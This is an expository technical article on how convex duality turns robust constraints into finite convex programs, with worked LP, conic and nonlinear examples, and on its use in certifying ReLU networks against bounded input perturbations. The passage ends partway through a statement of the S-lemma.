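# Convex duality in robust optimization and in certified defenses for neural networks

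## What is a robust optimization problem, and what is a certificate for a neural network?

Robust optimization is the branch of mathematical optimization that deals with decisions made before all the data are known. The decision maker fixes a set of values the unknown data might take, called the uncertainty set, without assigning probabilities to them. She then looks for the best decision that satisfies every constraint for every value in that set. Machine learning has a closely related problem. A neural network that classifies an image correctly may change its answer when the pixels are altered very slightly, and a user may want proof that no alteration up to a given size can cause this.

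Robust optimization and neural network certification both require a condition to hold at infinitely many points. Convex duality pairs each minimization problem with a maximization problem that bounds it from below, and it can often turn such a condition into a finite computation. The result is frequently exact in robust optimization but usually only a bound for neural networks, and much of the research since 2017 concerns how tight that bound is.

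### The planner's problem

A linear program (LP) minimizes a linear function $c^\top x$ subject to linear inequalities $Ax \le b$. The numbers in $c$, $A$ and $b$ come from measurements, forecasts and engineering estimates, so they are rarely exact. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, start from three assumptions about the planner who has to live with this. She must choose $x$ before the true data appear; she answers for the consequences only if the data fall in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$; and as long as they do, she cannot tolerate any violation of a constraint. Her problem is then

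$$\min_x \; \max_{(c,A,b)\in\mathcal{U}} \; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b \ \text{ for all } (c,A,b)\in\mathcal{U}.$$

This is the robust counterpart of the original LP. The planner can move the maximum from the objective into the constraints by minimizing a new variable $t$ and requiring $c^\top x \le t$ for all $c$. The remaining task is to handle constraints of the form "$a^\top x \le b$ for all $a \in \mathcal{U}$", or equivalently $\max_{a\in\mathcal{U}} a^\top x \le b$.

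If $\mathcal{U}$ is a finite list of scenarios, the planner writes one inequality per scenario and solves an ordinary LP. If $\mathcal{U}$ is continuous, there are infinitely many inequalities, one for each point. When each coefficient varies in its own interval, the worst case of a linear function lies at a corner of the resulting box, so listing the corners is enough. But a box in 20 dimensions has more than a million corners, and a ball has none. For this reason, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, dismissed scenario lists and looked for uncertainty sets, chiefly ellipsoids, that lead to an explicit convex program of moderate size. The next section derives such programs.

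Small errors in the data can make an optimal design perform far worse than expected. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed this with a truss, a structure of thin elastic bars that meet at nodes. The designer distributes a fixed total volume of material among the bars to minimize the compliance, the energy stored in the truss when a load deforms it. A stiffer truss has lower compliance. They optimized a cantilever arm for a single unit force pulling down at its tip. A stray force one-tenth as large, acting elsewhere, produced more than 3,360 times the compliance under the design load.

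The robust version treated the load as uncertain. Ten nodes can move in the plane, so a load is a vector with 20 entries. The uncertainty set was the smallest ellipsoid, centered at the origin, that contains both the nominal load and every load of Euclidean length up to 0.1. The robust design had compliance 1.0024 under the nominal load, a loss of 0.24%, and at most 1.003 under any load of length up to 0.1.

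A second example comes from ordinary linear programming. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski took PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from the public test library NETLIB, and assumed that the uncertain coefficients of one constraint were accurate to 0.1%. At the computed optimum, the worst such error violates the constraint by about 450% of its right-hand side. In a sample of 1,000 random errors, the constraint failed half the time, and in 18% of cases it failed by more than 150%. Protecting the solutions against errors of this size worsened the optimal objective value by less than 1% for each of the NETLIB problems.

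Robustness can worsen the objective value by more than this. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski explain the small loss by noting that practical problems are often degenerate, meaning that they have a large set of nearly optimal solutions. An ordinary solver returns a point on the edge of that set, while the robust counterpart selects one from well inside it. The loss should be larger when few solutions are nearly optimal.

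The idea was some 25 years old by then. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, let each column of the constraint matrix range over its own convex set, and showed that for resource sets of a special form an auxiliary LP solves the problem. His model protects against all the coefficients taking their worst values at once, which makes it very conservative. Ben-Tal and colleagues count only two publications on the subject in the following two decades. Interest revived around 1997, when several groups arrived at the subject independently. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimized the worst-case error of a least-squares fit and found that the method amounts to Tikhonov regularization, which penalizes large solutions, with a rigorous rule for choosing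 the penalty. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2007), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, credit the revival partly to fast interior-point methods for convex problems, which had just become available.

### Primal, dual and the gap between them

A small LP from the lecture course *Convex Optimization Notes* is enough to show what duality does. A graduate student needs 6 units of research progress and 9 units of course preparation this week. An hour of research work yields 2 units of the first and 1 of the second, an hour of course work yields 1 and 2, and the two kinds of hour cost her 5 and 4. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the hours, the primal problem is

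$$\min \; 5x_1 + 4x_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2x_1 + x_2 \ge 6, \quad x_1 + 2x_2 \ge 9, \quad x_1, x_2 \ge 0.$$

The plan $(1,4)$ satisfies both requirements and costs 21. Doubling the first inequality and adding the second gives $5x_1 + 4x_2 \ge 21$ for every feasible plan, so no plan is cheaper and 21 is optimal. Other multipliers also give valid bounds. Adding the two inequalities without scaling gives $3x_1 + 3x_2 \ge 15$, and since both coefficients are below the true costs, every feasible plan costs at least 15, which is a weaker bound than 21.

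The search for the best multipliers $y_1, y_2$ is itself an LP, the dual problem:

$$\max \; 6y_1 + 9y_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2y_1 + y_2 \le 5, \quad y_1 + 2y_2 \le 4, \quad y_1, y_2 \ge 0.$$

Weak duality means that every feasible choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the primal optimum. For example, $(1,1)$ gives 15. Strong duality means that the best of these bounds equals the optimum. Here the best bound is 21, given by $(2,1)$. The duality gap is the primal optimum minus the best dual bound, which is zero in this example. For LPs, the gap is zero whenever the primal problem has a finite optimum.

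The construction is not special to linear problems. To minimize $f_0(x)$ subject to $f_i(x) \le 0$, attach a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ to each constraint and define

$$g(\lambda) = \inf_x \Big( f_0(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x) \Big).$$

At any feasible $x$ the added terms are zero or negative, so $g(\lambda)$ cannot exceed $f_0(x)$, and therefore cannot exceed the optimum. This proof does not use convexity. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* points out that weak duality holds for nonconvex problems too, and that the dual is a convex problem even when the primal is not.

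Strong duality usually holds for convex problems, and Slater's condition, which requires some point to satisfy all the nonlinear inequalities strictly, guarantees it. Iancu (2025), in *Convex Duality and Optimality Conditions*, gives a convex problem where strong duality fails: minimize $e^{-x}$ subject to $x^2/y \le 0$, with $y \ge 1$. The constraint forces $x = 0$, so the optimum is 1. In the dual function, $x$ can grow while $y$ grows much faster, which sends both $e^{-x}$ and the penalty $\lambda x^2/y$ to zero. The best dual bound is therefore 0, and the gap is 1.

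Nonconvex problems normally have a duality gap. Suppose three items must go into two groups, with labels $x_i = \pm 1$, and we minimize $2(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)$ to separate as many pairs as possible. Two of the three items must share a group, so the minimum is $-2$. The best dual bound over all multipliers is $-3$. This bound is still valid, and it is enough to prove that the value never falls below $-4$.

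That dual is a semidefinite program (SDP), one of three classes of convex problem that recur in this subject. An LP has a linear objective and linear constraints. A second-order cone program (SOCP) also allows constraints $\|Ax + b\|_2 \le c^\top x + d$, which bound a Euclidean length by an affine function. An SDP can require a symmetric matrix whose entries are affine in the variables to have no negative eigenvalue. Every LP is an SOCP and every SOCP is an SDP. SOCPs generally take more computation to solve than LPs, and SDPs take more than SOCPs.

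### Networks, margins and certificates

A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which it applies to each neuron separately. With one hidden layer it computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

and deeper networks repeat the pattern. The output has one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. For an input with correct class $y$, the margin against a rival class $j$ is $m_j(x) = f_y(x) - f_j(x)$. A negative margin means a misclassification.

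The uncertainty set is now usually a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the input, often in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) wrote robust training in the planner's form. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\ell$ for the loss on a training pair $(x_i, y_i)$, the problem is

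$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i\big).$$

The weights correspond to the decision, and the perturbation $\delta$ corresponds to the unknown data. After training, only the inner problem remains, which is to determine for each input $x$ whether $m_j(x + \delta) > 0$ for every rival $j$ and every allowed $\delta$. This is again a constraint for each point of a continuous set. But because $\delta$ now passes through the ReLUs, it no longer enters linearly, the inner problem is nonconvex, and the worst perturbation need not be at a corner of the ball.

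A certificate is a proof that the answer is yes. Here it is a proven positive lower bound on every margin throughout the ball. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, calls this step an "infinite-to-finite" reduction. A program computes bounds on the scores that hold throughout the region, and a checker then needs to compare only finitely many numbers.

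*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) has an example small enough to do by hand. Two inputs $x_1, x_2$ range over $[0,1]$, which is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\tfrac12$ around $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Two neurons compute $z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac34)$, and the margin is $m = c - z_1 - z_2$. The paper takes $c = \tfrac12$ and proves that $m$ is never negative; with $c = \tfrac35$ the same argument gives a strictly positive bound. Because the ReLU is convex, its graph between $x_i = 0$ and $x_i = 1$ lies on or below the chord joining its endpoints, so $z_i \le x_i/4$. Adding these two inequalities to one quarter of each of $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$ gives $z_1 + z_2 \le \tfrac12$, so $m \ge \tfrac{1}{10}$ when $c = \tfrac35$. This bound also follows directly from the fact that neither neuron exceeds $\tfrac14$, but the proof by multipliers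 has the same form as the one for the student's timetable, extends to networks where the bound is not obvious, and can be checked by a short program in exact arithmetic.

An attack, by contrast, searches the ball for a point that the network misclassifies. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack starts somewhere in the ball, moves repeatedly in the direction that increases the loss, and steps back into the ball whenever it leaves. If it reaches a point with a negative margin, that point proves the network is vulnerable. If it does not, this is only weak evidence that the network is robust. In the example with $c = \tfrac25$, the margin at $(1,1)$ is $-\tfrac{1}{10}$, so the network misclassifies that point. A search that starts at the center never moves, because both neurons are switched off there and the gradient is zero, and it returns a margin of $\tfrac25$. A random start succeeds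 only if both coordinates exceed $\tfrac34$, which has probability $\tfrac{1}{16}$, and twenty independent restarts all miss about 27% of the time. With ten such neurons and $c = 2.4$, a single restart succeeds about once in a million.

The example is contrived, and the 2017 paper reports evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well in practice. But the points PGD finds only approximately maximize the loss, so the true worst-case loss can be higher. Training on the points an attack finds does not change this. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

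Certificates and attacks together bound the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. As *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) observes, the share with a certificate is a lower bound, and the share that survives an attack is an upper bound. An input that survives the attack but has no certificate may be vulnerable in a way the attack missed, or robust but beyond what the certification method could prove. Complete verification methods can determine which, but according to *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), the computation they require grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. The first certified defenses therefore used weak duality to obtain a bound that might be loose.

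## How does duality turn infinitely many constraints into a finite program?

A workshop makes two products that take 3 and 2 hours of machine time per unit, and the machine runs for 12 hours. The planner must choose quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $3x_1 + 2x_2 \le 12$. The two times are only estimates, so the constraint she actually faces is

$$(3+u_1)x_1 + (2+u_2)x_2 \le 12 \quad \text{for all } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

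If she makes two units of each product, the nominal time is 10 hours. If each estimate may be off by half an hour in either direction, the worst case is 12 hours, and the plan just fits. She can find this worst case by inspection because there are only two coefficients. Duality handles uncertainty sets that have too many corners to list, or none, and it works before $x$ is chosen.

A modeler can work on one constraint at a time, even when the same data enter several of them. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) illustrate this in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* with the constraints $x_1 + d_1 \le 0$ and $x_2 + d_2 \le 0$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. Although $d_1$ and $d_2$ cannot both equal 1, each can equal 1 when the other is zero, so a robust decision needs $x_1 \le -1$ and $x_2 \le -1$, just as if the two were unrelated. For constraints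 that are linear in the data, the modeler can also replace the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ by its convex hull, because a linear function has the same largest value on both. She then only has to handle a single linear constraint over a convex set.

### Three steps for a polyhedral set

Write the constraint as $(a+u)^\top x \le b$ and suppose that $\mathcal{U}$ is a bounded, nonempty polyhedron $\{u : Du \le d\}$. Gorissen and colleagues derive the robust counterpart in three steps, and the first only restates the condition as a worst case:

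$$a^\top x + \max_u \{\, x^\top u : Du \le d \,\} \le b.$$

For a fixed $x$, the inner problem is an LP in $u$. Its dual attaches a multiplier $w_k \ge 0$ to each inequality in $Du \le d$. If the multipliers satisfy $D^\top w = x$, then for every $u$ in the set

$$x^\top u = w^\top D u \le d^\top w,$$

so $d^\top w$ is an upper bound on the worst case. (The inner problem is a maximization, so its dual bounds it from above.) By strong duality for LPs, the smallest of these bounds equals the maximum, and the second step puts it in the maximum's place:

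$$a^\top x + \min_w \{\, d^\top w : D^\top w = x,\ w \ge 0 \,\} \le b.$$

The third step deletes the "min". The smallest value of $d^\top w$ is at most $b - a^\top x$ exactly when some feasible $w$ has a value that small. So $x$ satisfies the original constraint for every $u$ if and only if there is a $w$ with

$$a^\top x + d^\top w \le b, \qquad D^\top w = x, \qquad w \ge 0.$$

This is a finite list of linear constraints, and the planner adds $w$ to the decision variables alongside $x$. An LP solver can choose both at once because $x$ and $w$ never multiply each other, whereas $x$ multiplies $u$ in the original constraint. The list is also short. A box in 20 dimensions has many corners, but it needs only 40 inequalities and therefore 40 multipliers.

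In the workshop, the box consists of the inequalities $u_1 \le 0.5$, $u_2 \le 0.5$, $-u_1 \le 0.5$ and $-u_2 \le 0.5$. For the plan $(2,2)$, the multipliers $w = (2,2,0,0)$ satisfy $D^\top w = x$. Multiplying the inequalities by these weights and adding them gives $2u_1 + 2u_2 \le 2$, which proves that the total time is at most $10 + 2 = 12$ hours. The multipliers $(3,2,1,0)$ are also feasible, but they prove only that the time is at most 13 hours, which is too weak to show that the plan is safe. Every feasible $w$ gives a valid upper bound, so a poor choice may fail to certify a safe plan but can never certify an unsafe one.

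A maximum cannot be deleted in the same way. "The maximum over $u$ is at most $b$" means that the inequality holds for every $u$, but without the "max", the solver could choose whichever $u$ makes the inequality easiest to satisfy. For example, the plan $(3,2)$ needs 13 hours even if the estimates are exact, and it can take as long as 15.5. The solver would still accept it, because with $u = (-0.5,-0.5)$ it needs only 10.5 hours. Duality helps by converting the condition on every $u$ into a condition on some $w$, which optimization software handles routinely.

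### Balls and other conic sets

No finite list of linear inequalities describes a ball, so the planner needs a more general notion of inequality. A convex cone $K$ supplies one. She writes the uncertain part of the data as $P\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a vector of underlying uncertain factors, often far fewer than the coefficients they affect, and describes the possible factors by

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\zeta : h - F\zeta \in K\}.$$

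If $K$ is the set of vectors with no negative entry, the set of allowed $\zeta$ is the polyhedron $F\zeta \le h$. The second-order cone, which contains the pairs $(v,t)$ with $\|v\|_2 \le t$, gives balls and ellipsoids. The cone of positive semidefinite matrices gives more complicated sets, such as the set of $\zeta$ for which the largest eigenvalue of $B(\zeta)$ is at most some limit, where $B(\zeta)$ is a matrix with entries linear in $\zeta$.

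The multipliers now come from the dual cone $K^*$, the set of vectors $z$ with $z^\top s \ge 0$ for every $s$ in $K$. If $z \in K^*$ and $F^\top z = P^\top x$, then $z^\top(h - F\zeta) \ge 0$ rearranges to $x^\top P\zeta \le h^\top z$, which is the same bound as before. Each of the three cones just named is its own dual. The robust counterpart is

$$a^\top x + h^\top z \le b, \qquad F^\top z = P^\top x, \qquad z \in K^*.$$

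Sagnol (2017), in the TU Berlin lecture notes *Convex Optimization*, proves this equivalence under strict feasibility, meaning that $h - F\bar\zeta$ lies in the interior of $K$ for some $\bar\zeta$. Polyhedral sets do not need this condition. For other cones, it guarantees that the duality gap is zero and that some $z$ attains the best bound. The third step uses both guarantees.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Let the set consist of all $(\zeta_1,\zeta_2)$ with $\sqrt{\zeta_1^2+\zeta_2^2} \le \zeta_1$ and $\zeta_1 \le 1$. The first inequality forces $\zeta_2 = 0$, so the set is a line segment and the constraint $\zeta_2 \le 0$ holds everywhere on it. But the multipliers can only prove bounds of the form

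$$\zeta_2 \le \sqrt{M^2+1} - M$$

for some number $M$. With $M = 100$ the right-hand side is about 0.005. It approaches zero as $M$ grows and never reaches it, so the finite system has no solution, and the planner would reject a decision that is in fact safe. The fault lies in the description and not in the set. If she describes the same segment by $\zeta_2 = 0$ and $0 \le \zeta_1 \le 1$, the difficulty disappears.

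For the ball $\|u\|_2 \le \rho$, the condition holds at the center, and the dual has a simple solution. The counterpart requires a number $t$ with $\|x\|_2 \le t$ and $a^\top x + \rho t \le b$, and the best choice is $t = \|x\|_2$. If the two errors in the workshop's estimates have Euclidean norm at most 0.5, the plan $(2,2)$ takes at most $10 + 0.5\sqrt{8} \approx 11.41$ hours. The box gives 12 hours because it includes the corner at which both estimates are off by the full half hour, which the ball excludes.

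The following table gives the counterparts of $(a+P\zeta)^\top x \le b$ for the usual sets.

| Set of allowed $\zeta$ | Robust counterpart | Problem class |
|---|---|---|
| Box, $\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty \le \rho$ | $a^\top x + \rho\,\lVert P^\top x\rVert_1 \le b$ | LP |
| Ball, $\lVert\zeta\rVert_2 \le \rho$ | $a^\top x + \rho\,\lVert P^\top x\rVert_2 \le b$ | SOCP |
| Polyhedron, $D\zeta \le d$ | $a^\top x + d^\top w \le b,\ D^\top w = P^\top x,\ w \ge 0$ | LP |
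| Cone, $h - F\zeta \in K$ | $a^\top x + h^\top z \le b,\ F^\top z = P^\top x,\ z \in K^*$ | LP, SOCP or SDP, depending on $K$ |

In every row, the nominal constraint gains one term, which Gorissen and colleagues call a safeguard. This term is the largest value of $(P^\top x)^\top \zeta$ over the set of allowed $\zeta$, or equivalently the support function of that set evaluated at $P^\top x$. For a norm ball of radius $\rho$, the support function is $\rho$ times the dual norm, so a limit on the largest error leads to a sum of absolute values. More generally, a ball in the $p$-norm leads to the $q$-norm, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

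### Constraints that are nonlinear in the data

The method does not require the data to enter linearly. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial (2012), in *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities*, treat a constraint

$$f(a,x) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } a = a_0 + A\zeta,\ \zeta \in \mathcal{Z},$$

where $f$ is concave in $a$. Concavity is the natural requirement, because the inner problem maximizes $f$ over $a$, and maximizing a concave function over a convex set is a convex problem. Their theorem uses two functions:

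$$\delta^*(y \mid \mathcal{Z}) = \sup_{\zeta\in\mathcal{Z}} y^\top\zeta, \qquad f_*(v,x) = \inf_a \{\, a^\top v - f(a,x) \,\}.$$

The first is the support function of the set. The second is the concave conjugate of the constraint function with respect to the data. A decision $x$ is robust feasible if and only if some vector $v$ satisfies

$$a_0^\top v + \delta^*(A^\top v \mid \mathcal{Z}) - f_*(v,x) \le 0.$$

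One direction of the proof is short. By the definition of the conjugate, $f(a,x) \le a^\top v - f_*(v,x)$ for every $a$ and every $v$. As a function of $a$, the right-hand side is a flat surface with slope $v$ that lies on or above the graph of $f$. Its largest value over the uncertainty set is the left-hand side of the theorem's inequality, so if that value is at most zero, $f$ is at most zero throughout the set. The other direction, that some $v$ makes this bound on the largest value of $f$ exact, follows from Fenchel duality. It requires $f$ to be concave in $a$, the set $\mathcal{Z}$ to be convex and compact with 0 in its relative interior (its interior within the smallest flat space that contains it), and the nominal value $a_0$ to lie in the relative interior of the region where $f(\cdot,x)$ is finite.

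For a linear constraint $a^\top x - b \le 0$, the conjugate is $b$ when $v = x$ and minus infinity otherwise. The only usable slope is $x$ itself, and the theorem reduces to the table above. With a nonlinear constraint there is a real choice of slope. Consider $x\sqrt{a} \le b$ with $x \ge 0$, where $a$ can be anything between 2 and 4. The largest value of $va$ on this interval is $4v$ for a positive slope, and the conjugate works out to $b - x^2/(4v)$, so the counterpart asks for a $v > 0$ with

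$$4v + \frac{x^2}{4v} \le b.$$

At $x = 2$ the true worst case is $2\sqrt{4} = 4$. The slope $v = \tfrac12$ gives exactly this bound because the line $a/2 + 2$ touches the curve $2\sqrt{a}$ at $a = 4$. The slope $v = 1$ gives 5, which is a valid but looser bound. Because $x^2/(4v)$ is jointly convex in $x$ and $v$, a solver can search for both at once. The theorem guarantees this joint convexity whenever $f$ is convex in $x$ for each value of the data.

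The set appears only in $\delta^*$ and the constraint function only in $f_*$, so the support functions of ten sets and the conjugates of ten constraint functions are enough to write the counterparts of all hundred combinations. Both functions also have rules for building complicated cases from simple ones. For example, if $\mathcal{Z}$ is the intersection of $\mathcal{Z}_1$ and $\mathcal{Z}_2$, its support function at $y$ is the minimum, over all $y_1 + y_2 = y$, of the support function of $\mathcal{Z}_1$ at $y_1$ plus that of $\mathcal{Z}_2$ at $y_2$.

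Suppose the workshop's two estimates can each be off by half an hour, but the errors total at most 0.75 hours. This is a version of the budget set that Bertsimas and Sim introduced to rule out every error taking its worst value at once. For the plan $(3,1)$, the half-hour limits alone bound the extra time by 2 hours, and the limit on the total alone bounds it by 2.25. Splitting $(3,1)$ into $(2,0)$ for the half-hour limits and $(1,1)$ for the total gives a bound of $0.5 \cdot 2 + 0.75 \cdot 1 = 1.75$ hours. The errors $(0.5, 0.25)$ attain this bound, so it is exact.

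The conjugate of a sum of functions has a similar rule, but with a maximum over the splits. Gorissen (2015), in *Robust fractional programming*, points out that the planner can delete this maximum too, because it enters the counterpart with a minus sign: if the inequality holds for one split, it holds for the best one. Whether an operator can be deleted therefore depends on which side of the inequality it is on, as well as on whether it is a min or a max.

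Researchers still use the theorem to handle new kinds of uncertainty set. Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, propose a set for quantities that cannot be negative, such as prices or power demand. Boxes and ellipsoids include negative values of these quantities when the uncertainty is large. Suppose a constraint requires $a^\top x \ge b$ with $b > 0$ and $x \ge 0$. Once the ellipsoid is large enough to contain the origin in its interior, it also contains a vector with only negative entries, and no decision is robust feasible. Tanaka, Li and colleagues instead measure how far each coefficient has moved by $t - \ln t - 1$, where $t$ is the ratio of the true value to the nominal one. This function is zero at $t = 1$ and grows without limit as $t$ approaches zero, so the set never includes a value of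 zero or below. Its conjugate is $-\ln(1-s)$ for $s < 1$, and the robust counterpart is again an explicit convex constraint.

Robustness can make a problem easier. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial consider a constraint $\sum_i a_i f_i(x) \le b$, where the functions $f_i$ are convex and nonnegative. If a nominal coefficient is negative, say $-0.2$, the nominal constraint may be nonconvex. If each coefficient can move by $0.5$, the worst case replaces $-0.2$ with $0.3$. The robust constraint is convex when all the worst-case coefficients are nonnegative.

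When $f$ is not concave in the data, as with a norm of uncertain quantities, the "if and only if" becomes "if". The flat surface still lies above the graph, so any $x$ and $v$ that satisfy the inequality prove that $x$ is robust feasible, but some robust feasible $x$ may have no such $v$.

### The dual of a robust problem

So far the planner has applied duality inside a constraint, with $x$ held fixed, but the planner can also take the dual of the whole robust problem. Suppose the workshop earns 7 for a unit of the first product and 4 for a unit of the second. With exact estimates, it makes four units of the first product and earns 28. Now suppose each estimate may be off by half an hour. Because the quantities are nonnegative, the worst case adds half an hour to each estimate, so the robust constraint is $3.5x_1 + 2.5x_2 \le 12$. The best plan is then to make about 3.43 units of the first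 product, which guarantees a profit of 24.

The dual of a production problem describes a merchant who wants to buy the workshop's 12 machine hours at a price $y$ each. He minimizes his total payment, $12y$, but for the hours that go into a unit, he must offer at least what the workshop would earn from that unit. With exact estimates, this means $3y \ge 7$ and $2y \ge 4$, so he offers $7/3$ per hour and pays 28.

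In *Duality in robust optimization*, Beck and Ben-Tal (2009) proved that the dual of the robust problem gives the merchant the most favorable data, a result they summarize as "primal worst equals dual best." His constraints need to hold for only one choice of the uncertain times, and he may make that choice. He takes 3.5 and 2.5 hours, offers 2 per hour and pays 24, which equals the robust profit. He can pay this little because the manufacturer, who prepares for slow production, undervalues her machine hours. Under his own worst case, the two amounts would not match. If the products took only 2.5 and 1.5 hours, each hour would be worth more to the workshop, and he would have to pay 2.8 per hour, or 33.6 in total.

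The proof exchanges the order of two operations. For a general convex problem that minimizes $g(x;u)$ subject to $f_i(x;v_i) \le 0$, the two duals are

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\, \min_x\, \max_{u,v} L \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\, \max_{u,v}\, \min_x L, \qquad L = g(x;u) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x;v_i).$$

The left problem is the dual of the robust problem, and the right one is the ordinary dual with the data chosen as favorably as possible. In the right problem, $x$ is chosen after the data, so the optimal value never exceeds that of the left problem. If $L$ is convex in $x$ and concave in the data, and the uncertainty sets are convex and compact, a minimax theorem makes the two values equal. If the robust problem also has a finite optimum and satisfies Slater's condition, both equal its optimal value.

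Beck and Ben-Tal show with a one-variable example why the objective must be concave in the uncertain data. Suppose we want to minimize $|\alpha x + 2|$, where $\alpha$ can be anything from 1 to 3. For each fixed $\alpha$, $x = -2/\alpha$ makes the error zero, so the dual has value zero for every $\alpha$, including the most favorable one. But no single $x$ makes the error zero for every $\alpha$. The best choice is $x = -1$, whose worst-case error is 1. The dual of the robust problem and the dual under the most favorable data therefore differ by 1, because the absolute value is convex in $\alpha$ rather than concave.

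For linear problems, the theorem gives a second way to compute a robust solution. Gorissen describes three steps: write the dual for known data, let the solver choose the data, and convert the result to a convex problem. The conversion is necessary because the price $y$ now multiplies the uncertain times. In the workshop, the new variables $v_i = y(a_i + u_i)$ remove these products. The limits $|u_i| \le 0.5$ become $|v_i - y a_i| \le 0.5y$ and the price constraints become $v_1 \ge 7$ and $v_2 \ge 4$, so the problem is linear again. Its multipliers give the optimal $x$. *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* extends the principle to nonlinear problems, and to problems in which the uncertain quantity is a probability distribution from a given family rather than a vector of numbers.

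### Adding scenarios one at a time

A planner can also solve the problem without the dual. The cutting-plane method starts with a short list of scenarios, often just the nominal data, and solves the problem for that list. It then searches the uncertainty set for the scenario in which the current solution violates the constraints most. If it finds one, it adds it to the list and solves again. In the workshop, the first plan is to make four units of the first product, which would take 14 hours in the worst case. Adding the scenario with times 3.5 and 2.5 leads to the plan with profit 24. This plan is feasible for every scenario in the box, so the method has found the robust optimum by solving two small LPs.

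Gorissen and colleagues recommend this approach when no tractable reformulation exists, and note that it can be faster even when one does. Each new constraint has the same form as the old ones, so a linear problem stays linear, whereas reformulating it for a ball-shaped uncertainty set turns it into an SOCP. *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds that the method does not need a convex uncertainty set and produces actual worst-case data, which are easier to interpret than multipliers. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), it often gets close to the optimum within very few iterations.

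Experiments have not shown either reformulation or cutting planes to be better in general. Fischetti and Monaci (2012) compared the two methods on problems with budget sets and found cutting planes up to a hundred times faster for linear programs, while reformulation did better on problems with integer variables. *Reformulation versus cutting-planes for robust optimization* (Dunning, Lubin and Bertsimas, 2015), a broader study, did not confirm this pattern. Neither method dominated for polyhedral sets. For ellipsoidal sets, reformulation was better on linear programs, and there was no clear winner on problems with integer variables. Running both methods in parallel cut the running time to between 50 and 75% of what either needed alone. Cutting planes did better in a nonconvex application, the blending of streams in a network of pools. *Global and Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Quadratic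 Programs* (2025) attributes this result to the complexity that the dual variables add to an already difficult problem.

When stopped early, the cutting-plane method can be too optimistic, whereas the dual method can be too conservative. A finite list of scenarios is a relaxation of the robust problem, so an intermediate solution may look better than the true robust optimum but fail for a scenario not yet on the list. In the dual method, any feasible set of multipliers proves that its $x$ is safe, even if the multipliers are far from optimal. The cutting-plane method reaches a comparable guarantee only when an exhaustive search finds no violation above a small tolerance. For a linear constraint and a convex set, this search is an easy convex problem. If the constraint is not concave in the data, a local search can miss the worst scenario, so finding no violation proves nothing.

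## When is the reformulation exact, and when is it only an approximation?

The dual reformulation of a robust constraint $f(a,x) \le 0$ is exact when $f$ is concave in the data $a$ and the uncertainty set is convex, given the regularity conditions described earlier. Finding the worst case is then a convex problem, so every local maximum is global.

Suppose that $f$ is convex in the data. Its largest value over a bounded polyhedron lies at an extreme point, and a box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ extreme points. If $f$ is linear, choosing the worse end of each interval separately gives the worst corner, but if $f$ is nonlinear, the worse end of one interval can depend on the choices in all the others.

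"Concave" has opposite meanings in this literature, depending on how the constraint is written. In 1998, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski wrote constraints as $F(x,\zeta) \ge 0$ and assumed that $F$ is concave in the data, which means that $f$ is convex when the constraint is written as $f \le 0$. This lets the planner replace the uncertainty set with its convex hull, but it does not make the worst case easy to find, as concavity of $f$ can. Only functions that are affine in the data are both convex and concave, so uncertain linear programs have both advantages.

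*Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski, 2012) shows that a robust constraint can be intractable even when it contains no decision variable. The example requires $\|Q\zeta\|_2 \le 1$ for all $\zeta$ with entries between $-1$ and $1$, where $Q$ is a known square matrix. Squaring the left side gives $\zeta^\top B\zeta$ with $B = Q^\top Q$, and every positive semidefinite $B$ can be written this way. An algorithm that checked such constraints quickly could therefore find the maximum of $\zeta^\top B\zeta$ over the box for any such $B$, by rescaling $B$ and bisecting. But computing this maximum is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Approximating the maximum within 4% is also NP-hard, even with randomized algorithms.

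### One ellipsoid and the S-lemma

A ball has infinitely many extreme points, yet the worst case of a quadratic function over a ball is easy to compute. The reason is a result called the S-lemma. Write $M \succeq 0$ when the symmetric matrix $M$ has no negative eigenvalue. Let $A$ and $B$ be symmetric matrices of the same size, with $\bar z^\top A\bar z > 0$ for some $\bar z$. Then

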